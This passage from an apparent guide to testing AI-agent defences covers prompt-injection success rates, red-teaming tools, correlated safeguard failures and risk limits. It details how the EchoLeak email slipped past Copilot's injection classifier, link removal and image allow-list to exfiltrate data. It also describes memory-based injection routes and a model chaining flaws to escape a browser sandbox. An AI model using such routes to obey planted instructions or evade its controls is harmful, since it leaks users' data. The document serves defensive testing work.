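The July 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the most recent repeated-attempt figures here. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to that competition, selected because they worked on several models. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested the others through their public services, which may have included some.

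These results can be compared with two older ones. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each in its 2025 experiment, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an earlier Anthropic model. The last column of this table applies the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt rate:

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
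|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than the formula predicts. The formula overestimates this benefit when some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, because extra attempts on an easy scenario are wasted and extra attempts on a very hard one keep failing.

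Successful attacks can be concentrated in a minority of scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. Those successes fell in 13 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard, about 27 would have had at least one success. In a similar test where the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios, so the attacker's success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%. A team should report the share of scenarios with any success alongside the average success rate, and look closely at the scenarios where attacks succeeded.

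Anthropic thinks these conditions favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times without anyone noticing. But in the coding test, the attacker had practised against earlier models, so one that had practised against Opus 5 itself might do better.

Anthropic's browser test resembles direct access because it uses only scenarios where the agent is certain to see the malicious text. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking. With a filter on incoming text and a classifier on outgoing actions, they succeeded in none, with ten attempts per scenario. That is a strong result, but by the rule for zero bypasses, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

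OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% of queries for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These are averages per query and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's rates over 15 attempts. OpenAI also used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra and to run this test, so a very different attacker might succeed more often. Its jailbreak tests guard against this problem by including attackers that weren't used in training. One of these tests also counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within the attacker's budget, which would be a useful measure for injection too.

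These figures don't measure the chance that an attack on a particular company will succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's rates, which come from test environments. Rates can also vary widely between uses of the same model. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts worked in a coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts worked on an agent that used a graphical interface. A team can use published rates as a first estimate of how often its assistant will obey hidden instructions, but it still has to test its own goal-lock.

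### Tools for running the attempts

Software can run most of a test with hundreds of attempts. Schneider describes several free tools, including these three:

- PyRIT, from Microsoft, rewrites attacks in other languages, encodings and formats, sends them to the target and scores the replies.
- garak, from Nvidia, scans a model with a collection of attacks and checks the replies with matching detectors. Some of its attacks adapt to earlier replies.
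- Promptfoo runs security tests as part of a team's software release process, which makes it easy to repeat a test after a change.

PyRIT suits the goal-lock, whose classifier returns its verdict as a reply, but is less suitable for controls on actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT can't observe real tool calls, track an agent's internal state or test how several agents work together. It can hold long conversations with an agent, but has no built-in way to detect gradual changes in the agent's behaviour. It also needs an expert to choose the attacks and interpret the results, partly because many models that could write the attacks refuse to.

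The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes that it will disable the firewall. PyRIT can score that sentence, but it can't tell whether the agent called the firewall's controls. A tester who reads only the agent's replies can also miss a successful attack. In Schneider's tool-server scenario, the agent answers correctly but the keys go to the attacker, so that tester would record the attack as blocked. The Alliance recommends comparing the agent's replies with a record of its tool calls. To test the email assistant's tool restriction, for example, the tester should check the file store's log for any request the assistant made during a summary.

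## What node results show about a whole attack path

A team that knows how often its goal-lock fails still wants to know how likely an attacker is to steal the attachments. Schneider's answer is to "test locally, reason globally". He compares this to surgery, where the surgeon operates on one spot after a diagnosis of the whole body.

Reasoning from node results to a whole path depends on five assumptions:

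- The tree contains the route that the attacker will take.
- The attacker can reach the point where the test started.
- The test inputs resemble what the earlier steps would deliver.
- The team knows how often the controls on the path fail together.
- Memory, timing and the order of tool calls don't change the outcome.

Schneider concedes that a direct-access test can't establish whether an attacker can reach the control, how the later steps combine, or how memory, tool order and timing affect the outcome. For the highest-risk paths, he still wants path tests, which run an attack from entry point to goal against the assembled system. His list of limitations leaves out attack routes that are missing from the tree, but EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability mentioned earlier, shows why it should include them.

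### EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim used it to steal data with a single email containing instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put sensitive data into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser requested that address to load an image, which sent the data to the researchers' server.

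The email had to get past three safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it stopped | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Text that openly gives orders to an AI | Instructions that seemed to address the human reader |
| Link removal | Outside links in the usual format | Outside links in a less common format |
| List of approved image sources | Images from unknown sites | A request through an approved Microsoft service that fetches outside pages |

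The researchers found these weaknesses one at a time. The first version of their attack worked only if the employee clicked a link. An image needed no click, but the browser blocked it because its source wasn't on the approved list. One approved service got around the block if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A second service got around it without any action by the employee.

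*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and that there was no evidence of real attacks. The case study relies heavily on the account of Aim, which sells protection against such attacks. But Microsoft also took the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) seriously, rating its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

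Suppose a team had tested each safeguard separately, using well-known injection phrases for the classifier, ordinary links for the link removal, and an unknown site for the image list. All three would probably have passed. If each had stopped 95% of its test inputs, multiplying the failure rates would have given an attacker a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting past all three, but the researchers' email did so because they had designed it to.

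The tree could also have been incomplete. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so a tree that listed outgoing email as the only way to get data out would have shown no possible leak. The last step of the email assistant's tree covers only outgoing mail, so the tree has the same gap if the assistant's replies can display images.

The attack also depended on Copilot retrieving the email, which a team might have considered unlikely for any one message. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on many everyday staff topics, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various subjects. Ravia doesn't say how often this worked. A team can measure the rate for its own assistant by placing such an email in a test mailbox, asking typical questions and counting how often the email enters the context.

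A related attack, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an outside site. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the agent's own servers, so it might never have passed through the employee's browser or the company's monitoring. A filter on the company's network could therefore pass every node test without being on this attack path.

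### Two controls on one path

Suppose the goal-lock misses 15% of attacks, and the company adds a classifier that checks outgoing emails and misses 10%. If the attacker has to get past both, the chance of success depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that judge the same attacks:

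P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two bypass rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. A correlation of zero means that the second control misses the same share of attacks whether or not the first has missed them. For rates of 15% and 10%, the formula gives:

| How the failures are related | Both miss | Second control's bypass rate on attacks that passed the first |
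|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5% | 10% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 6.9% | 46% |
| Full overlap | 10% | 67% |

With full overlap, every attack that the email check misses also gets past the goal-lock, so the goal-lock adds no protection. The correlation is then about 0.79 instead of 1, because the two controls have different bypass rates.

Schneider gives 5% as an example of a limit a company might set for high-impact paths. Of the three cases in the table, only the independent case meets it, and any correlation above about 0.33 would put the path over the limit. The two bypass rates don't show which case applies. A team that tested each control on a different set of attacks would have no information about the correlation.

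The remedy is to test the second control on the attacks that passed the first. The chance of passing both is then:

P(both miss) = p₁ × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

For example, 45 of the 300 hijacked plans in the earlier test got past the goal lock. The tester lets the assistant carry out those 45 plans in a sandbox, with any controls in between switched off, and gives the emails it drafts to the outgoing check. If the check misses 21 of the 45, its conditional bypass rate is 47%, and the bypass rate for the two controls together is 0.15 × 0.47, or 7%, the same as 21 successes in 300 attempts. The 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 10.5%, so the combined rate probably exceeds the 5% limit, but the team would need more attempts to be confident.

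This test also gives the second control more realistic inputs, because the assistant wrote the emails while following a hijacked plan. Malicious emails that a tester writes by hand might be too obvious or too strange.

The same rule applies to longer paths, where the tester runs each control against only the attacks that got past all the earlier ones. But few attacks reach the later controls. With the invented rates for the email assistant, about 20 of 300 malicious emails would get past the goal-lock, and probably none of those would get past the tool restriction. The tester then has to develop more attacks that pass the early controls, or start the later tests from plans and emails written to resemble those that got through.

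The goal-lock's 15% needs the same check. The tester collected the hijacked plans with the other controls off, so some of them came from emails that the trust filter would have stopped. If the emails that get past the filter also tend to produce plans that get past the goal-lock, the rate for this path is higher than 15%.

### Why controls fail together

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, a system meant to keep working as long as one server survived. If an attacker must guess a well-chosen password for each server, attacking all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of attacking one. If every server has the same hidden flaw, attacking all 13 takes only slightly more effort than attacking one. Two classifiers built on the same language model may also share a flaw.

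Giving the classifiers different models doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. In experiments, programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs, though engineers had hoped their failures would be independent. Together, the programs were still much more reliable on average than one program alone.

Littlewood and Strigini explain the correlation with two intrusion detectors, A and B, which watch a network for attacks. Even if the detectors' failures on any specific attack are independent, some attacks are harder than others for both. The chance that both miss the next attack is:

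P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates, and the covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for A to detect also tend to be hard for B. It can be negative if each detector tends to catch the attacks the other misses, and then the rate at which both miss is lower than the product of Q_A and Q_B.

Designers can try to avoid shared failures between controls in three ways. They can keep the controls apart, so a fault in one doesn't spread to the other. They can build the controls differently and hope that their weaknesses differ. Or they can choose each control because it is strong where the other is weak, which requires test results for each type of attack.

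The goal-lock's results by type of plan show how much this choice can matter. The two email checks below are invented and have the same average bypass rate:

| How the plan departs from the user's task | Goal-lock | Email check A | Email check B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 1% | 0% | 28% |
| In another language or an encoding | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Over several steps that each look harmless | 16% | 8% | 4% |
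| By presenting the theft as part of the task | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| **All plans** | **15%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Missed by the goal-lock and this check** | | **3.0%** | **0.4%** |

The last row assumes that the two controls fail independently within each type. Simple multiplication would give 1.5% for both pairs. An attacker who always presented the theft as part of the task would get past the goal-lock and check A about 10% of the time. With check B in place of check A, no single type of plan would succeed more than about 0.6% of the time.

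The team can also calculate an upper bound without assuming that the controls fail independently within each attack type. Two controls can't both miss more attacks of a type than the better one misses alone, so the team takes the lower miss rate in each row and averages these rates. The upper bound is 10% with check A and 2.7% with check B. Check B therefore meets the 5% limit for this mix of attacks, however much the failures overlap within each type.

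### Measured failures of language-model guardrails

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often controls on agents' actions fail together. The data included 560 actions that a control should have blocked. The five controls were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges, three of them Claude models and one recorded as GPT-5.5.

| Pair of controls | Separate bypass rates | Predicted if independent | Observed |
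|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge missed about half of what the first had missed, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. All six pairs of judges, including those from different companies, failed together more often than chance would explain. Choosing a second judge from another company may therefore help less than using a different kind of control.

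Some of the overlap arises because certain actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimates this share at between 32% and 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses, but can't identify what causes the rest or how much comes from shared training data. Nobody adapted the attacks to the controls, and an attacker who knew the text patterns could write an action that matched none of them. Even without anyone trying to evade them, the patterns missed 53% of harmful actions in a set of cases from outside their usual field.

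A better result at one node may also leave the result for the whole path unchanged. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which cut the pattern control's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The combined system was no safer, because three judges working together had already caught every extra action the new patterns stopped. These rates count an action sent to a human as missed, while those in the table count it as caught. Switching between the two methods reversed five of the study's conclusions. A team with an approval screen can choose between them by measuring how often its reviewers refuse such requests.

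Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two older open models and had adaptive attackers try to get harmful answers from them. On the model they studied most closely, five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference to the main attack. The attack success rates they calculated from separate tests were lower than the assembled system's measured rate in every comparison precise enough to show which was higher. The assembled system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. These were jailbreaks of chat models, so the figures don't carry over to agents, but they are direct evidence that separate tests can make a combined system look better than it is.

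Two safeguards in that study could fail on the same harmful request without failing on the same input, since the prompt that defeats one may be easy for the other to catch. If testers run the adaptive node tests described earlier, spending two days breaking the goal-lock and two more breaking the email check, they end up with two sets of attacks but no evidence that one attack can pass both. For an important pair of controls, testers should develop attacks against both at once.

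### Shared nodes in the calculation

Multiplying estimates along a path can give a wrong result when controls are correlated. A step that appears in two places in the tree causes a similar error, even when every estimate is correct. In the earlier example with a shared filter, the error made an attack look more likely than it was. Under an AND node, it can instead make the system look safer than it is.

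Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show this with a tree of three leaves, which cost the attacker 3, 2 and 4. Here is the same tree with steps from the email assistant added for illustration:

```
Steal the attachments (AND)
├─ Get instructions to the assistant (OR)
│  ├─ Write a convincing email: cost 3
│  └─ Take over an employee's account: cost 2
└─ Get the files out (OR)
   ├─ Take over an employee's account: cost 2
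   └─ Find a flaw in the outgoing controls: cost 4
```

The usual calculation, working up from the leaves, gives a cost of 2 for each OR node and 4 for the root. But the attacker needs to take over the account only once, so the true cost of the root is 2.

Probabilities have the same problem. If each of the three steps has an independent 20% chance of success, the usual rules give each OR node 36% and the root about 13%. The correct figure for the root is about 23%, because the attacker succeeds whenever the takeover works (20%) and also when it fails but both other steps work (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%).

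Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues convert larger trees into binary decision diagrams. Each step appears at most once on any path through the diagram, so a shared step can't be counted twice. The diagrams are often compact in practice, but they can become enormous in the worst case. The researchers prove that finding even the smallest successful attack is computationally hard in general. They leave open how to analyze trees that have both shared nodes and ordered steps. Many trees for AI agents have both, so a team may have to list the complete attacks and calculate from that list.

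When a test shows that a shared control has failed, the team must update every copy of it in the tree. A copy is easy to miss if people drew the branches separately and gave the same control two names.

### Results from the middle of the tree

A team may have a result for an inner node before it has results for the leaves, for instance from a real incident or a partial path test. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to use such data. The method treats the tree's rules and the known values as constraints and uses software to search for values that satisfy all of them.

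Their small example is a thief who can take money from a bank account through a cash machine or by hacking the account. The fastest attack takes as long as the quicker of these two routes. If the fastest attack takes 5 units of time and the cash machine takes 7, hacking must take 5. If someone then reports that hacking takes 3, the data contradict each other. Knowing only the fastest time leaves many possible times for the slower route.

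The same reasoning works for the email assistant. Suppose testers send 1,000 malicious emails, and 120 of them lead to a hijacked plan that the goal-lock allows. Under the invented rates, content scanning, the trust filter and the goal-lock would together let through about 68 of the 1,000 (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 6.75%). Each of the 120 emails got past all three controls, so each control must have a bypass rate of at least 12% for these emails. If the first two controls together let through 45%, as predicted, the goal-lock missed about 27% of what reached it instead of the predicted 15%. Or one of the earlier controls may be weaker than the team thought. The team could tell which control was weaker by logging how far each email got.

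Buldas and colleagues also tried their method on a tree of 20 nodes for cash-machine fraud, with published data for five of them. Adding expert knowledge about which attacks are more common lowered the software's estimate for stealing a card from 50% to under 1%. The software also found a conflict between the expert knowledge, under which two kinds of fraud were equally likely, and the published data, which gave them different rates. One version resolved this by dropping one of the published rates, and another by adjusting both slightly.

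The case also shows that such checks can miss a tenfold error when many of the tree's leaves are unmeasured. The text calculates a 4.6% yearly chance of fraud per machine, from 83 frauds over six years at 300 machines, but the software's input was 0.46%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The software still found values that fitted the published data, by assigning a very low probability to criminals getting access to a machine.

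### Path tests

Memory, timing and tool order are hard to test at a single node. A goal-lock test usually starts with a clean context, so it misses an attack that depends on a note the assistant saved in an earlier session. A node test can also miss a delay, such as when a classifier returns the right answer only after the mail tool has run. Tool order can cause harm even when every call is legitimate by itself, for example if the assistant reads a contract for one task and includes its terms in a reply for another.

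In a path test, the tester sends an email to the assistant's real entry point and checks whether a harmless marker file reaches an outside test mailbox. The assistant should have the same memory, tools and settings as in ordinary use, and the test should run over several sessions if the attack works through memory. The tester should log each step, because the final result alone won't show which controls failed.

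Some testers should work without seeing the tree, for the same reason that an automated search for missing nodes should run without it. The EchoLeak researchers worked similarly, trying one exfiltration route after another until one succeeded.

A successful path test proves that the attack is possible under the test conditions. A failed test is harder to interpret. If the tool restriction stops every attempt, the team learns nothing about the goal-lock's bypass rate or the controls on outgoing mail. To find out, the team needs node tests or a second path test in the sandbox with the tool restriction switched off.

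Path tests also need many attempts to support a very low success rate. By the rule for zero bypasses, a team would need about 7,500 independent attempts without a success to support the 0.04% calculated for the email assistant. A large error in the calculated rate would show up in far fewer attempts. On a path with only the goal-lock and the outgoing check as controls, 100 attempts would produce one or two successes on average if the controls failed independently, and about seven if their failures had a correlation of 0.5.

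## Choosing a fix after a failed test

Suppose the node test of the email assistant's tool restriction goes badly. The restriction turns out to be a sentence in the assistant's instructions, and every hijacked plan overrides it. The team can get from this failure to a decision in five steps:

1. Mark the control as failed wherever it appears in the tree, and set the attacker's chance of getting past it to 100%.
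2. List every path that depends on it. Here there are two: one starts with a malicious email and the other with a poisoned document in the company's files.
3. Work out what remains on each path. With the invented rates used so far, an email attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.3, or 2.0%, of attempts. The document skips email scanning, so its rate is 2.25%.
4. Compare each result with the risk limit. The company wanted fewer than 1% of attempts to succeed, so both paths are over it.
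5. Choose a response.

Schneider describes much the same sequence, but he has the team check whether later controls can compensate for the failed one. Earlier controls can also compensate if the attacker has to get past them.

### Setting the risk limit

As an example, Schneider limits the residual bypass rate to below 5% for high-impact paths and below 15% for medium-impact ones. He calls these limits policy choices that depend on a company's risk appetite, not industry norms, and he gives no derivation for them.

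A company that copied the 5% limit might be surprised by what it had agreed to. If the limit applies to each attempt, 20 independent attempts a year would give a 64% chance of at least one theft. Even the 1% limit allows an 18% chance. A company that knows what yearly risk R it will tolerate, and expects k attempts a year, can work out the limit for one attempt:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k)

To keep the yearly risk of a successful attack at 5%, each attempt can have at most about a 0.26% chance of success if there are 20 attempts a year. With 1,000 attempts, the limit falls to about 0.005%, which no classifier is likely to meet by itself.

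The limit should apply to the root as well as to each path. Ten independent paths with a 4% chance each would all meet a 5% limit, but an attacker who tried all ten would have a 34% chance of success.

### Four responses

The team can improve a control, add another that fails in different ways, remove a capability or permission, or accept the risk. The table compares these options for the email path, including two versions of removal. All the figures are invented. As before, the company expects 20 attempts a year and loses $100,000 per theft. Each interrupted task takes two minutes of an employee's time, valued at $50 an hour, and the year has 250 working days. The yearly cost is the expected loss from theft plus the value of this lost time. It excludes the cost of building the fix.

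| Response | Attempts that succeed | Tasks interrupted per day | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 2.0% | 0 | $40,500 |
| Improve: a more sensitive goal-lock misses 7.5% instead of 15% | 1.01% | 30 | $32,750 |
| Add: code blocks attachments the user didn't name, and misses 10% | 0.20% | 45 | $22,800 |
| Remove: no file access during summaries | 0% | 60 | $25,000 |
| Remove: no outside email during summaries | 0% | 15 | $6,250 |

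Halving the goal-lock's bypass rate halves the path's probability but leaves it just above the 1% limit. A tool restriction closes the path if it holds. Blocking outside email also closes the path, and it inconveniences users less because few of them want to summarise a thread and email an outsider in the same request, and those who do can send the email themselves.

The ranking changes when the team considers other harms. A hijacked assistant could send the attacker the text of the thread it is summarising. That attack succeeds 2.0% of the time, with or without access to the file store. The better goal-lock would halve this rate too, since both attacks have to get past it, but the attachment check wouldn't reduce it.

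Improving a control can also mean changing how people use it. For reviewers who approve everything out of habit, Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny when the approval rate goes above 95%. But if only one request in a thousand is malicious, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Planting malicious requests, as in the approval test described earlier, would be a more reliable way to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

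Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for important nodes. Because failures of different controls are often correlated, the 10% in the table must be the new check's miss rate on attacks that have already passed the other controls.

To remove a capability, the team has to enforce the limit outside the model. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, guidance from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, states that a request from a model is not an authorisation decision, so the server or gateway has to check identity and permissions itself. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call against a written policy before it runs, and passing along the identity of both the agent and the user who started the task. For the email assistant, the simplest version is to start each summary without credentials for the file store, so that a hijacked plan has none to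 use.

Accepting the risk makes sense when every fix costs more than it saves, or when the company needs the assistant before a fix is ready. Someone accountable for the possible harm should accept it and record the reason and an expiry date. The tree should still show the control as failed, or the next calculation may use the old 2% for a restriction that stops nothing. If the team chooses any other response, the new figure is a forecast until they repeat the test.

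### Comparing fixes with CVSS scores

A team without test results can still compare fixes by rating how much harder each one makes an attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, do this for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. They draw an attack-defence tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to those records. On most paths, the attacker gains a foothold before carrying out the attack.

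In place of probabilities, they use the exploitability score from CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which security teams use to rate software flaws. They match each step to a published flaw that resembles it and take over that flaw's ratings:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors cover where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR), and whether a user must act (UI). The maximum score is 3.89, for a simple attack over a network that needs no privileges and no user action. Under MATRA's rule, an OR node takes the highest score from the nodes below it, and an AND node takes the lowest. Impact counts only at the root, where it adds 3.60 for each of the three goals.

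A control changes one or more ratings. Multi-factor login, for example, raises the privileges an attacker needs to hijack a user's account, which lowers that step from 2.84 to 1.23. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each control a cost level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), based on engineering work, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience to users. They then compare four sets of controls against prompt injection:

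| Controls | Foothold | Attack | Whole path | Score with impact | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Device checks against hijacked computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Controls on all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Cleaning and separating the model's inputs | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Controls on all footholds, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

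Protecting one foothold helps only a little, because the attacker can use another. Human approval is the most expensive control at level 4, yet adding it when all footholds already have controls doesn't improve the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this result as a strength of the method, since it helps teams avoid paying twice for the same protection. They would still consider approval as a last resort for high-impact clinical actions.

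The paper makes the same comparison for attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks. Limiting which tasks can run and in what order reduces the score to 5.3. Protecting every foothold instead, or doing both, gives the same score.

A team can't use the cost levels to tell which set of controls gives the best value. Controls on all five footholds include the device checks and several other measures, so they must cost more than the device checks alone, but their rating of "2–3" looks lower than the device checks' "3". The team would need to estimate the total cost of each set.

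The tree is also biased towards the foothold controls because every prompt injection in it starts with a foothold, such as a stolen account, a hijacked computer or a malicious user. An attacker who plants instructions in an outside document that the assistant reads needs none of these, so better logins and device checks wouldn't stop them. For this route, cleaning the inputs would reduce the score to 2.22 and the foothold controls would do little or nothing, which reverses their ranking.

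One of the scoring rules has a similar bias. If at least half of the footholds are complex to achieve, the rule rates the attack that follows as complex too. In one example, a control makes one of two footholds complex to achieve, which is enough to lower the score for the attack step. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this rule conservative, but it lowers the estimated risk even though an attacker could still use the other foothold.

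### Whether CVSS can stand for likelihood

Exploitability describes what an attack requires, which is related to but different from how often it succeeds. If better training halved the share of malicious instructions that a model obeyed, none of the four ratings would have to change. Any filter that moves the complexity rating from low to high multiplies the score by about 0.57, whether it stops 10% of attacks or 99%. The method counts human approval as one more user action that the attack requires, so a reviewer who approves everything lowers the score as much as a careful one.

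The scores also separate few of the paths, since 13 of the 15 main branches score 7.5 before any controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this clustering to their choice of easily reached, high-impact attacks. They advise using the scores for comparisons and paying more attention to how much a control changes a score than to the absolute score.

That is a reasonable use early in a project, when nobody has built anything to test. Published ratings make the assumptions easier to challenge, and the tree shows which stage limits the attacker. But a score of 5.3 can't be compared with a limit of 1%, and the scale has no score for a completely closed path, because it always adds the impact. In their companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi rated likelihood directly on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how much an attacker must know about the organisation's procedures and how technically difficult the attack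 is. Those ratings are judgements too, but they are at least about the right quantity. Once a team has measured a bypass rate, it should use that rate instead.

### Structural limits and filters

One simple way to apply David C's preference for limiting what a system can do is to avoid what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent session has it when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three when it summarises a stranger's email. Schneider treats data theft as a matter of time in any such session, whatever the tree shows for individual nodes, and his fix is to remove one of the three for that session.

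Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) turns a similar idea into a limit of two out of three properties per session: processing untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks in which no data leaves the company, such as an injected instruction to delete customer records.

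The case against relying on filters has grown stronger as attackers gain better tools. In April 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Schneider quotes Anthropic's warning in the assessment that safeguards that work mainly by slowing attackers down may become much weaker against attackers who use AI models. He counts the goal-lock, the uninformative approval screen and an untested allow-list among these safeguards.

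Halving the goal-lock's bypass rate from 15% to 7.5% halves the chance that a single attempt gets past it, but helps much less against an attacker who can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 80% to 54%, and with 50 attempts it is still 98%. This argument is weaker for the approval screen, since an attacker can't send one reviewer thousands of strange requests without someone noticing. It doesn't apply to an allow-list with a mistake in it, which stops every attacker except those who find the mistake.

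Structural limits can also break, so a team should test them too. According to Schneider, the same model chained four flaws together to escape a web browser's sandbox, a structural limit that skilled engineers built and maintain.

A more common problem is that the limit works but the attacker uses a route it doesn't cover. OpenClaw's sandbox, for example, left email and image addresses open. Blocking outside email during summaries could fail in the same way if the assistant can still display images from outside addresses. The block also doesn't help when a user asks the assistant to reply to the attacker's message, because outside email has to be allowed then.

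Memory gives an attacker another way to combine all three properties. One session reads the attacker's email and saves a note, but it can't send data out. A later session can access private data and send email to outside addresses, but it reads only the note and no new messages from strangers. Each session appears to have only two of the properties because the note isn't counted as untrusted content. To prevent this, the team has to treat anything a session writes as untrusted if that session has read untrusted content.

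Some harms fall outside both rules. The query that took down the fictional booking platform didn't change a record or send anything out, so an agent that could only read web pages and query the database could still run it.

These gaps are the best reason to keep a filter after adding a structural limit. The goal-lock examines the plan, so it may catch a theft through a route that nobody put in the tree. A structural limit protects only the routes it covers, but on those it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. For a high-impact path, it makes sense to add the structural limit first and use the filter for whatever remains. If the structural limit would make the agent too limited to be useful, the team should calculate the risk over many attempts before relying on a better filter instead.

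### Controls that a standard does not require

A company may also choose its controls to pass an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes AIUC-1, a security, safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and revises it every quarter. An accredited auditor issues a certificate that lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. Schneider explains that core controls apply to every organisation by default, while supplemental controls are audited only if the organisation lists them in a signed statement of scope.

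*AIUC-1* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, links this standard to a list of the ten main risks of AI agents. A team that has labelled a tree node with one of these risks can look up the related requirements. According to the document, a match shows "relevance, not sufficiency", so meeting the requirement may still leave the node open. The document also identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements.

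Tool-definition pinning was in one of those areas. In the tree for the malicious tool server, pinning guards the node where someone alters a legitimate tool after approval. In May 2026, the crosswalk had no requirement to cite for it. By the July 2026 release, according to Schneider, the standard had gained an evidence item, B006.3, that names controls for detecting unauthorised changes to tool definitions. The item is supplemental, so a company can pass its audit without pinning tool definitions. Teams should check the current release before they cite an item, since the crosswalk still refers to at least one requirement that the standard has retired.

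Schneider worries that someone will later revise the company's controls to match the standard and remove pinning because the standard doesn't require it. He therefore records pinning on the tree node as a compensating control, with the attack path as the reason. Anyone who wants to remove it then has to explain what else would stop that attack.

The record should also say how much pinning achieves. Suppose there are three independent ways for a tool to become dangerous, each with a 5% chance in a year:

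- The supplier was malicious from the start, so the approved description already contains the instructions.
- Someone changes the description after approval.
- Someone changes what the tool does and leaves the description alone.

Together, the three give a 14.3% chance that at least one occurs. Pinning detects only the changed description, so even if it never fails, the chance of at least one of the other two is still 9.8%. Checking that messages arrive unaltered, one of the principles in RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, wouldn't detect any of the three, because a dishonest supplier's text arrives exactly as the supplier sent it.

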